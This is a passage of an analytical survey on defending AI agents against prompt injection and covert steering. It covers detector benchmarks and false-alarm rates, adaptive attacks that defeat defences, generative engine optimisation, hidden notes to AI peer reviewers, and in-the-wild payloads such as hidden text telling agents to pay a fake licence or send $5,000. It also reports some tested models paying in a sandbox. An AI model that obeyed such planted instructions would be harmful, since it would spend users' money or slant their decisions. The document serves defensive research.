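PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 texts from BIPIA, including complete emails and tables with and without planted instructions. PIGuard caught 97.9% of the injections across both halves of BIPIA. It caught 95.1% in the test half alone, where none of the attacks appeared in the training data. But the attacks in both halves came from the same source and were planted in the same kinds of material, so the 95.1% shows how PIGuard does on text much like its training examples.

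PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. When Liu planted all 62 in τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing a new one. Only nine attacks were new, so the small difference means little, but training on an attack's wording evidently didn't help much once the surrounding text had changed. For Horizon-Labs, Liu found no text from the three benchmarks or InjecAgent in the training sources checked, but those sources did include tool responses with planted instructions. Detection seems to depend on whether a detector was trained on the kind of text it will screen. The evidence for this is thin, since only these two detectors had enough published about their training to check, and Liu searched only for exact copies.

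In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found a similar problem with harmless text. One of their detectors had an F1 score above 0.98 on text like its training data, but it flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects, taken from public collections. Training on extra harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written in the same style as those examples, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. No threshold they tried gave both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on the public prompts. They chose the public prompts to provoke false alarms, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.

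Detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls also have trouble with new settings. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained several on a synthetic benchmark called AgentDrift. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, none of them distinguished hijacked sessions from normal ones better than chance. One of the designs was nearly perfect when it was both trained and tested on AgentDojo. Alignment Checks from LlamaFirewall, which was trained on neither benchmark, did much better. It ranked a hijacked session as more suspicious than a normal one about 93% of the time.

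Liu calls the detection rates in the re-test upper bounds, because all the attacks came from fixed lists and an attacker who knew the detector would do better. Liu also set the 1% threshold using the same harmless texts that were used to test the detectors. This favours the detectors, since a company has to choose its threshold before it sees the texts it will screen. The false-alarm results don't depend on the attacker, but the rates could be different for real web pages and documents, which are messier than AgentDojo's records.

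### When attacks are rare

Even with the best of these results, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. Suppose one tool output in 1,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 82% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 contain injections, and the detector flags 82 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless outputs, so only 82 of the 1,081 alarms, or about one in thirteen, are real.

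In general, if *p* is the share of outputs that are injected, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Raising detection from 82% to 100% would make only about 9% of the alarms real. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would make 45% of them real. A developer who has to choose should therefore usually work on false alarms first. Another option is to check only at important decisions, such as a large payment, where attacks make up a bigger share of cases. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this for detecting impostors.

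This problem tends not to show up in published tests. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none varied that share. One of their own detectors ranked a hijacked session above a normal one about 88% of the time, but if 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise about twelve false alarms for every correct one.

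The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with the number of tool calls in a task. If false alarms are independent, the formula for an attacker's repeated attempts gives this chance, with the false-positive rate in place of the success rate and the number of tool calls in place of the number of attempts.

| Tool calls in the task | At a 1% false-positive rate | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
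| 18 | 17% | 2% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |

The longest task in AgentDojo's first version takes 18 tool calls, but a programming agent such as Codex can make hundreds in one turn. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would make such an agent nearly unusable if the software stops the task at every alarm. If the software only removes the flagged output, the agent can continue, but without information it may need.

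The formula tends to overstate somewhat how many tasks would stop, because tasks vary in length and false alarms are not quite independent, so several may fall in the same task. AgentDojo's tasks average about 3.5 outputs each. At PIGuard's false-alarm rate of 29.5%, the formula predicts that about 70% of tasks would stop, but Liu measured 59.8%.

### When the attacker adjusts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations, but most had rates above 90% in these tests. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard performed best of the four detectors, but attacks against it still succeeded 71% of the time. Human testers, in a competition with more than 500 entrants, succeeded in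 every scenario.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger sending an email may lack, including ample computing power and, when attacking detectors, feedback on each attempt. Nasr and colleagues defend this as normal in security research, where the aim is to find out whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort that would take. Their results are strong evidence that a near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks is a poor guide to how a defence will perform against a determined attacker. They are not evidence against limiting an agent's permissions, because none of the 12 defences restricted the agent's actions in the way CaMeL does. All 12 relied on wording the prompt differently, training the model or detecting the attack.

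Their finding that human testers outperform automated attacks is already out of date. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time and the human testers collectively 100%, so the researchers urged developers to keep using human testers. Nine months later, OpenAI's GPT-Red far outperformed human testers.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a less privileged attacker, who learns only whether an attempt succeeded and makes few attempts. The benchmark generates new attacks for each combination of agent and defence. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, PIGuard stopped all of the fixed attacks, but 28.0% of the generated ones succeeded. Against ProtectAI, the attack success rate rose from 7.2% with fixed attacks to 15.4% with generated ones. The effect was smaller on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the success rate against PIGuard rose from zero to 4.6%.

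PIGuard scored perfectly on the fixed attacks, but Liu found that it caught only 2.1% of AgentDojo's injections. The difference is probably due mostly to the detection threshold. At its default setting, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the injected outputs in Liu's test, but it also flagged a fifth of the harmless ones. Ma and colleagues also found that PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the completion rate for ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half. A buyer who saw only the attack success rate would miss these losses and think PIGuard was an excellent defence.

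A good score can also come from the model's own resistance to attack rather than from the defence. Only 0.3% of the fixed attacks succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so every defence that Ma and colleagues tested on it looked nearly perfect.

Attack success also depended on how the user worded the request. If the bakery's manager asks the assistant to pay a stated sum to a named mill, there are no details left for an attacker to fill in. But if the manager asks it to do whatever the mill's latest email requires, the assistant takes its instructions from the email, and a planted request can look like part of the task. On GPT-4o mini with PIGuard, generated attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified everything and 54.2% where the user had left the action open.

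Defences that restrict the agent's actions resisted attacks better. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate at or below 11% however vague the request was. Some of the researchers behind ROPE also worked on AutoDojo, so an independent test of it would be stronger evidence. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. DRIFT relies partly on a language model's judgement while the agent runs, and the generated attacks more than doubled the attack success rate against it on every model, for example from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o mini. Limits on the agent's actions seem most reliable when ordinary code enforces them.

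### When the document gets longer

Attacks on Meta SecAlign 8B had near-zero success rates on short texts. But on LongPIBench's long papers, CVs, code reviews and email threads, Liu and colleagues measured an average success rate of 78% for one familiar attack.

The first version of Prompt Guard raised more false alarms than the second in one test and fewer in another. In the fifteen-detector test, the first version flagged 31.9% of AgentDojo's short harmless outputs, and the second flagged almost none. On LongPIBench's harmless documents, the first version flagged at most 4%, while the second flagged between 41% and 95%, depending on the task. But the first version missed 37% to 98% of LongPIBench's attacks, while the second missed at most 5%. A recruitment firm that installed Prompt Guard 2 because of its results on short outputs might find it flagging two in five honest CVs. Splitting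 documents into segments and checking each one did not solve the problem, because every additional segment is another chance for a false alarm.

Newer models are affected too. Planted text that claimed to come from someone in authority succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6, averaged over the four tasks. Without an attack, the model gave the answer the attacker wanted 8% of the time. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.77% against GPT-Red's indirect attacks, but LongPIBench places the whole document in the user's message for GPT models, and OpenAI trains its models to give that message more authority than a tool's output. The 61% therefore shows what can happen when a developer pastes strangers' documents into the user's message, not that the training failed at what it was meant to do.

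### What fixed tests are still good for

One argument for fixed tests is that they catch gross weaknesses with little effort. A developer can reject JasperLS without testing it against an adaptive attacker, because it would have stopped 97.9% of AgentDojo's tasks when there was no attack. A defence that fails against well-known attacks is unlikely to do better against new ones, and a fixed list lets a developer check quickly whether an update has made things worse. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender led on one agent benchmark and came first and third on the other, so the results are not all noise.

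This reply holds for the weakest defences but is much less convincing for the strongest. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a simple pair of filters achieved perfect security on four public benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and attributes this to weak attacks, flawed measures of success and programming errors in the benchmarks. Once a simple defence gets a perfect score, the benchmark can't show whether another defence is better.

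A second reply is that nobody should rely on one layer of defense, and different layers can fail on different attacks. Suppose a detector stops 82% of attacks and the model resists 97% of them. If the failures are independent, 0.54% of attacks succeed (0.18 × 0.03). But if every attack that succeeds against the model also gets past the detector, 3% succeed and the detector adds no protection. An adaptive attacker looks for attacks that get past both, so the true rate is likely to be higher than 0.54%.

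Nasr and colleagues found that combining several detectors did not solve the problem, though they still consider detectors "useful—but limited" for stopping unsophisticated attacks. Layers of different kinds should be more likely to fail independently. A persuasive email may fool both a detector and a model because both depend on its wording, while a rule that only allows payments to approved accounts applies whatever the email says. The results for CaMeL in AutoDojo fit this argument, but AutoDojo tested each defence separately, so they don't show how much a detector adds to a system that already has such rules.

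### A test that could settle the matter

A convincing test would use a working agent that handles data, including long documents, that neither the detector's makers nor the model's developers had seen. The testers would set every threshold in advance and run each defence separately and in combination. They would report the successful attacks, completed tasks and false alarms over a plausible range of attack rates.

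The attackers would include people and programs, and each defence would face the same number of attempts. Some attackers would know exactly how the defence worked, as in Nasr and colleagues' study, and others would learn only whether they had succeeded. Comparing their results would show how much a defence depends on secrecy. The testers would also run the usual fixed attacks on the same systems, to see whether scores on those attacks predicted the results against adaptive attackers.

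If detectors kept most of their detection rate at a false-positive rate near 0.1%, the case for screening would be much stronger. If a trained model resisted attackers its developer had never trained against, the low attack success rates reported by OpenAI and Anthropic would deserve more trust. If detectors and trained models both failed but fixed limits still stopped the attacks, developers would have good reason to accept those limits even though the model would complete fewer tasks. Vetting prompts and tools at their source would need a separate trial, in which the attacker can alter a tool after it has been approved.

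Even a good result would be provisional. Nasr and colleagues point out that a test can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust, so someone would have to repeat the test as models and attackers change. Tests with adaptive attackers are still uncommon. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations, and only one included such attackers.

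## Can steering be detected when the text contains no command?

A detector can look for a command planted in a web page, but the slanted buyer's guide in the bakery example contains none. Defenders disagree about whether anyone can detect this kind of hidden steering, and about where ordinary persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

### Why a search for instructions fails

An assistant that has read the guide does what the manager asked and makes no unexpected tool calls. The bias is visible only by comparing its answer with the one it would have given without the guide, which nobody has seen.

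*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains why filters miss such text. It studies generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing web pages so that AI search tools will cite them. A company might add statistics, references and an authoritative tone to its page without changing any facts. Neither fact-checkers nor injection detectors then flag the page, because they find no falsehoods or commands in it. Good pages also contain statistics and references, so a filter that penalised these features would remove some of the best sources.

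In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested two other filters on agents that run many searches and write a report with citations. The first filter flags text that is hard for a language model to predict, because some attacks contain garbled strings. The promotional text in this study was more predictable than ordinary posts, so the filter would have removed the ordinary posts first. The second filter flags finished reports that differ from normal ones. But one extra recommendation changes so little of the text that a manipulated report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to each other.

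### How far web content moves recommendations

*Position* (2026), a paper on the risks of GEO, describes two ways to influence AI search. A seller can rewrite its own site or spread favourable posts across platforms that AI search often cites.

Both can have large effects in lab tests. Li and colleagues tried seven rewriting methods on five models, and the attacks succeeded 50.32% of the time on average. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), added text put a chosen product first in 80.3% of tests on four models from 2024 and 2025. But *SAGEO Arena* (2026) notes that most such tests give the model a fixed set of documents that already includes the rewritten page. On the open web, the page must first rank high enough for the assistant to read it.

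Zhang and colleagues included that step. They intercepted the search results of three open research agents and added about 13 words of praise for a made-up product or business to one page that anyone can post on, such as a Reddit thread. The agents' reports mentioned the fake product or business in 22 to 37% of all runs, and in 38 to 51% of runs where the altered page came up. In another test, they added a longer passage to the end of complete Reddit threads. The passage made up at most 4% of the text the agents retrieved, but 30 to 53% of the reports that drew on those threads mentioned the fake product or business. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, so current models may be harder to influence.

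Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, paid a GEO vendor to promote a fictitious company, then traced the accounts that published the articles to others that promoted the same clients. This led them to 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms, with 466,357 articles that they classified as paid promotion. On one platform the median account had nine followers, so the articles can hardly have been meant for human subscribers. Unlike the companies that Microsoft found planting notes in assistants' memories, this network mostly published ordinary-looking rankings and recommendations.

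They then asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, shoppers' questions. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. Counting every page that names a client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. In a second set of questions, the answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brands in the same categories 68% of the time.

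These figures don't show how many recommendations the articles caused, because nobody knows what the assistants would have answered without them. The number of articles a client had published did not predict how often the assistants named it. In the first set of questions, answers named the client 59% of the time when a cited page named it and 15% of the time otherwise. The pages may have influenced the answers, but a brand's popularity would produce the same pattern, since web pages and assistants would both mention a popular brand anyway.

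### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deception. This distinction is harder to apply when an assistant is involved, because the assistant reads the guide's reasons and the manager sees only a summary.

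At least four criteria could separate manipulation from legitimate marketing. Li and colleagues use intent, because honest and malicious marketers use the same methods. Tang and colleagues use concealment, following Chinese advertising rules that treat an unlabelled paid article as covert advertising even if it is accurate. Two other possible criteria are whether the text changed the model's answer and whether the user would have agreed to the influence. The four criteria lead to different conclusions about three real practices.

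| Criterion | Unlabelled paid article | Hidden note to AI reviewers | Open request that AI systems leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to deceive | Manipulation if the writer wanted it to pass as independent | Manipulation, unless the authors meant it as a trap | Legitimate |
| Concealment from the reader | Manipulation | Manipulation | Legitimate |
| Effect on the answer | Manipulation only if the answer changes | Manipulation only if a reviewer uses AI and the note works | Manipulation if the site's absence changes the answer |
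| Lack of the user's consent | Manipulation if the user wanted independent advice | Manipulation, since the editors never agreed | Unclear, since the user did not agree to lose a source |

Intent is hard to establish in marketing. A mill that adds delivery figures to its page may want to inform customers, attract AI citations or both, and the page looks the same in each case. The effect on the assistant's answer is easier to measure, but judging by effect would mean blaming an honest mill whose clearly written page won a recommendation and excusing a deceptive campaign that failed. Labeling paid articles avoids both problems, provided the assistant passes the label on to the user.

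Hidden notes to AI reviewers came to light in July 2025. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 papers with such notes in white or tiny letters. Fifteen contained requests for praise, for a recommendation to accept the paper, or for both. The other three contained an outline for the AI to follow for the whole review, including which trivial weaknesses to mention. One author planned to withdraw the paper, but another defended the note as a trap for "lazy reviewers" who use AI where the rules forbid it.

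Lin replies that a real trap would contain an instruction that does not benefit the author, such as one to review a different paper, whereas all 18 notes favoured their authors. An author interviewed in the Blog of the APA's *LLM usage and manipulation in peer review* (2025) said that a reviewer would notice such an odd result and work around it. This is a fair objection to crude traps, but the interviewer pointed out that a hidden note can contain an instruction to add something inconspicuous, such as a made-up citation, which would reveal the reviewer's use of an LLM without improving the verdict.

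The organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, later set a trap of this kind by hiding instructions in the submitted papers that would subtly mark any review written by a language model. Shah, Gorman and Kamath (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 398 reviewers broke a promise not to use such models, and that the conference rejected 497 papers connected with these reviewers, about 2% of submissions. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* quotes Shah as saying researchers overwhelmingly supported this. Another scientist, Atito, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers.

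Both the authors and the organisers hid text from reviewers, so concealment from the reviewer does not distinguish the two cases. The difference is that the organisers rely on the reviews to choose papers, and they knew about their own marks, which favoured nobody. The authors stood to gain from their notes and hid them from the organisers too. A better criterion is therefore whether the influence is concealed from the person who relies on the answer. By this standard, a paid article is manipulation only if it is unlabelled.

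Unlike the buyer's guide, an open request to AI systems contains a command and is legitimate. In 2026, Google scanned the public web for planted instructions and found many sites that ask AI systems not to crawl them. An assistant that complies may give a different answer, but it can tell the user that it left out a site at the owner's request. Google also found a site that lures AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. This goes well beyond a request because it wastes the systems' time by deceiving them.

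Some such requests are hidden. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found about 15,400 planted instructions, of which about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content. About 70% of all the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. Hiding a request there isn't necessarily dishonest, since it is addressed to programs, but the user can learn of it only from the assistant.

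### Comparing answers with and without a source

A tester can compare a model's answers with and without a text to see whether the text changes them, instead of searching it for a suspicious line. The tester asks the manager's question equally often with and without the buyer's guide, and keeps the model, its settings and the other sources the same.

This test was easier for Zhang and colleagues because they promoted things that do not exist. No agent ever mentioned one without having retrieved the planted text, so a single mention was enough to show an effect. Penrose is a real mill that the assistant sometimes recommends without any steering, so the tester has to compare how often it does so with and without the suspect text.

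Suppose the assistant puts Penrose first in 20 of 50 runs without the guide (40%) and in 25 of 50 with it (50%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.10 ± 0.19.

The guide may therefore have raised Penrose's share by 29 percentage points, lowered it by 9, or had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real shift from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs roughly

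*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

runs with the guide and the same number without it.

| Penrose first without the guide | Penrose first with the guide | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 40 |
| 40% | 60% | 95 |
| 40% | 50% | 385 |
| 40% | 45% | about 1,530 |
| 40% | 41% | about 37,800 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. A company that sells to thousands of bakeries could profit from a shift of five points, but one bakery is unlikely to run a test large enough to detect it. An AI search provider could run such a test, because it can spread the cost over all its users.

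The tester also needs to know which page to suspect, because checking many pages makes a false alarm more likely. If the assistant read 12 harmless pages and the tester checks each one separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). A stricter threshold lowers that chance but requires still more runs.

Removing pages one at a time can fail to reveal steering when many pages repeat the same claim. In Tang and colleagues' study, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles that named one bicycle brand, many of them with a slogan calling it king of the road bikes. When asked to rank road-bike brands, Baidu's assistant Wenxin repeated the slogan in two of three runs. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 had the brand or the slogan in their titles. Removing any one of these pages would probably change nothing, so a tester would have to remove the whole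 group at once to see its effect.

Recording the full ranking, not only the winner, also helps. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes tests of shopping agents in which a rival seller lost out even though the shopper still received an acceptable recommendation. Checking only whether the shopper got a good product would have missed this.

### Reordering sources, swapping names and scoring passages

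A model may favour a source because of its position in the prompt, so the tester shuffles the order of the sources between runs. If the model chooses Penrose only when the guide comes first, position matters at least as much as content.

Swapping names helps show whether the preference comes from the sources. The tester swaps "Penrose" and "Northfield" throughout the retrieved pages, including the web addresses. If the assistant now recommends Northfield, it is following what the pages say about the mill. If it still recommends Penrose, the preference probably comes from somewhere else, such as a saved memory or the model's training.

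To find the passage that matters, the tester can remove one passage at a time and measure how much less likely the recommendation becomes. The contribution of passage *i* is

*c*ᵢ = log *P*(Penrose | all passages) − log *P*(Penrose | all passages except *i*).

Suppose the model recommends Penrose with a probability of 0.60 when it has every passage. Removing the paragraph about Northfield's late delivery lowers the probability to 0.45, so that paragraph scores 0.29. Removing the paragraph about packaging lowers it only to 0.59, for a score of 0.02. The tester would therefore check the late-delivery claim first. If the provider does not reveal probabilities, the tester has to estimate them from repeated runs, and the sample sizes above apply.

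Two passages that make the same point can both score near zero, because removing one leaves the other in place. Removing random groups of passages and averaging the results reduces this problem. Omissions are harder to detect, because a missing sentence can't be scored. The guide leaves out Penrose's own late deliveries, so the tester would have to know about them, add them to the sources and see whether the recommendation changes.

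A report's citations are a poor substitute for these measurements. Zhang and colleagues counted citations and mentions separately because an agent can cite an altered page without mentioning the product the page promotes. They also warn that a page can influence a report without being cited.

### Comparing the visible page with the extracted text

Detecting hidden notes takes much less effort. Lin recommends that journals turn each page of a paper into an image, use text recognition to read the words a person would see, and compare them with the text that software extracts from the file. White or microscopic text appears only in the extracted version.

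This comparison needs no list of suspicious phrases, so it also works on a hidden note that contains a false claim instead of a command. But it would flag ICML's marks along with the authors' notes, and on web pages it would flag harmless items such as image descriptions for blind readers. A difference therefore justifies a closer look but doesn't prove manipulation. The bicycle articles would pass because, like the buyer's guide, they hide no text.

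### Looking at the publisher instead of the text

Tang and colleagues argue that paid campaigns can be detected from how they publish. Their software assigned an account to the network if it promoted several clients, shared copied titles with another account, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. They checked this rule against 72 accounts that a person had labelled without seeing these signals. The rule found 92.3% of the accounts that belonged to the network, and 92.3% of the accounts it picked out did belong to it.

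These patterns also outlast changes in writing style. After Chinese television exposed the trade in March 2026, the network moved away from ranked lists, which fell from 50% of its promotions on one platform in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. A detector trained on the old articles would have become outdated, but a rule based on coordinated posting does not depend on the format. The rule would miss the buyer's guide if Penrose had paid for only one article, because detecting coordination requires several.

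Li and colleagues train the search tool's ranking program to place a page rewritten to attract citations below its original version and below another honest page relevant to the same question. The answering model then receives written advice on how to use the sources that remain. This defense reduced the attack success rate from 50.32% to 6.20%, and the models still used 94.12% of the honest evidence.

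That is a large improvement, but the rewritten pages state the same facts as the originals, so the ranking program must be learning to penalise a writing style. An honest mill that hires a good copywriter could drop in the ranking along with Penrose. Li and colleagues define manipulation by intent, which their program cannot detect.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A change in an answer harms the user only if it affects what the user believes or does. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured such effects over an unusually long period. They recruited registered voters from three US states to use an assistant they had built, and after four weeks randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the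 subject fitted the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for a single open conversation. The 95% interval for the covert effect, −1.6 to 3.7 points, includes zero. A more sensitive three-question scale did detect a small effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

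Covert steering had a smaller effect than the open conversation partly because 40% of the covert group never encountered the argument, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Even among people who did encounter it, Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

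The assistant in this experiment had instructions to persuade, so the result applies most directly to a company that slants its own chatbot. A stranger who plants text on the web cannot make an assistant raise a subject week after week. But the planted text reaches people just when they ask about that subject, and someone who asks which flour mill to use may place an order the same day. Velez and colleagues say that biased sources could have larger effects than those they measured.

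They also expect that outside auditors could catch a company slanting its chatbot if they repeated the same questions over time and watched for changes in the answers. An auditor could track recommendations of flour mills in the same way. But a sudden rise in recommendations for Penrose could come from a paid guide, a new version of the model or better flour, so the auditor would still have to find the source and test the answers without it.

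## How much manipulation has been found in use, and who is harmed by it?

Experiments can measure what planted text does to a model, but not how often people plant it outside the lab or whom it harms. Some security researchers think most of the evidence still comes from other researchers' demonstrations, while others think criminals are already using these attacks against ordinary users.

The answer depends on whether one counts attempts, successful attacks or harm. The white line on Penrose's page is an attempt as soon as the mill publishes it. The attempt succeeds if an assistant reads the line and ranks Penrose first because of it. The bakery is harmed only if it then buys worse or more expensive flour. News coverage often merges these stages. Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, wrote that attackers were now carrying out such attacks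 against AI systems in use, and cited reports by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Both reports document text on web pages, but neither identifies an agent in use that followed the text's instructions.

### Google's search of the public web

Google published the broadest of these searches in April 2026. It used Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages each month. A program first picked out pages with well-known injection phrases, such as ones addressing an AI directly or telling it to drop its instructions. Google then used Gemini to classify each passage by its purpose and by whether it fit the page's subject, and people reviewed the results.

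The second and third steps were necessary because most of the phrases appeared in research papers, blog posts and security articles that quote attacks to explain them. Searching for phrases does not separate these quotations from actual commands. The remaining matches fell into six groups, each of which would harm different people.

| Purpose | Example | Who would be harmed if it worked |
|---|---|---|
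| Prank | Make the assistant change its tone | The user, slightly |
| Guidance | Add useful context to a summary | Usually nobody |
| Search promotion | Favour this business over others | The user and the rival businesses |
| Deterrence | Keep AI systems off the site | The user, who loses a source, and sometimes the AI's operator |
| Data theft | Send credentials to an email address | The user or the user's employer |
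| Destruction | Delete every file on the computer | The user |

Google found only a few attempts at data theft, and its published example looks like an experiment by the site's author. It saw little sign of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. It thought the commands to delete files were unlikely to succeed, and attributed most of what it found to individual site owners who were experimenting or joking. Some of the promotional texts were more elaborate and seemed to come from automated marketing software.

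Between November 2025 and February 2026, detections in the malicious category rose 32%. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Detections would triple in a year at this pace, but three months is a short period on which to base a forecast.

The archive also leaves out places where a serious attacker might prefer to work. It has no emails, calendars or private documents, and it lacks most social media because it skips sites that require a login or block crawlers. The first step of the search also misses attackers who write like an ordinary colleague, as in OpenAI's example of the email about a restructuring, because they use none of the well-known phrases it looks for. The low sophistication that Google reports is therefore partly a product of its method. Google accepts that it may have missed uncommon wording and that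 its findings "might be only part of the bigger picture".

### What security companies found on particular sites

Three security companies have published harmful examples from live websites. All three sell products that block such pages, so they have a reason to make the threat sound advanced, and they tend to claim more in their headlines than their evidence supports.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by the research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes twelve cases and separately details a scam page that sells "military" glasses at a fake discount. The scammers made 24 separate attempts, using text hidden in the page, to persuade an AI advertisement checker to approve the page. The victims would be people who saw the advertisement and paid for the glasses, and they might never have used an AI assistant. Unit 42 calls this the first real-world bypass of AI advertisement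 review, but also says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a checker in use.

Unit 42 grades severity by what the attacker wanted, because it can rarely see which techniques succeed. A hidden one-sentence instruction to delete a database therefore counts as critical, even if no agent would obey it. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make the AI produce something irrelevant. Destroying data accounted for 14.2% and getting past content checks for 9.5%.

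In April, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten planted texts that Forcepoint had found. One contains step-by-step directions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Others look less like crime. One is an instruction to write a poem about corn, another to work the word "cows" into summaries of a blog, and a third has a label that includes the words "AI funnies". Sewani suggests that the label was meant to make the text look harmless to anyone inspecting the code, but the text may really be a joke. A fourth contains a request for a secret key and mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking contest, so it may be part of a puzzle.

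Sewani concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but gives no example of an agent taking one. He also infers organised tooling because several sites use the same template, but people copying a joke from one another would also produce shared templates. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

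Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July, comes closer to describing one. Someone had built a website that posed as documentation for Python software and pushed it up the search results. Hidden text told AI agents that an error would go away once they bought a $3 licence, payable by card or in cryptocurrency. The visible page made the same demand of human programmers. Zscaler traced the site to an account on the code-sharing service GitHub that had ten projects, each linking to a similar site.

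Zscaler tested the trick by building an agent that could browse and pay, with no spending limit, and running it on 26 models. Four paid: two Llama models from 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for AI systems to treat it as the real one. It fooled no model that could also see the genuine site. Without that comparison, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another.

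Zscaler ran the payment test in a sandbox with no real money, though it describes these results as "measurable real-world impact". The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet is better evidence about losses, since anyone can look up the payments it has received. It had received some payments, but all were larger than the amount the site asked for, so they probably came from something else. Only the payment company can see card payments. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler's Amit Banker suggests that the attacker may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. If so, victims might not notice the loss either.

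None of this establishes that an agent in actual use made a payment. Yet OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, lists "financial losses" among the results. Zscaler documented no such loss, but a researcher who counted entries like this one would include it.

Adding up the companies' findings would also count some sites twice. Forcepoint and Unit 42 both list the page with the $5,000 PayPal request, and Unit 42 also lists one of the sites in the payment scam Zscaler reported.

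### Tools for sale

Criminals have begun to sell software for writing these attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in late July 2026, describes tools advertised on closed forums from about $150 a month. They generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions for AI agents. Some mail programs add an invitation to the calendar before the user accepts it, so an assistant that summarises the day's meetings may read the hidden instructions without the user having opened anything.

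Proofpoint sells email security, but its account is more restrained than most. It calls the methods experimental and doubts that an agent would process the text in one of the PDF examples. It also says that the vast majority of reporting on prompt injection so far comes from research and speculation rather than from attacks in use. As late as November, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) noted that Proofpoint had not established widespread exploitation.

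An advertisement shows that a seller expects buyers, but not that the product works. Forum sellers have as much reason to exaggerate as security vendors do, and Rapid7, another security company, points out that independent checks of criminal AI tools are scarce.

### EchoLeak and the missing victims

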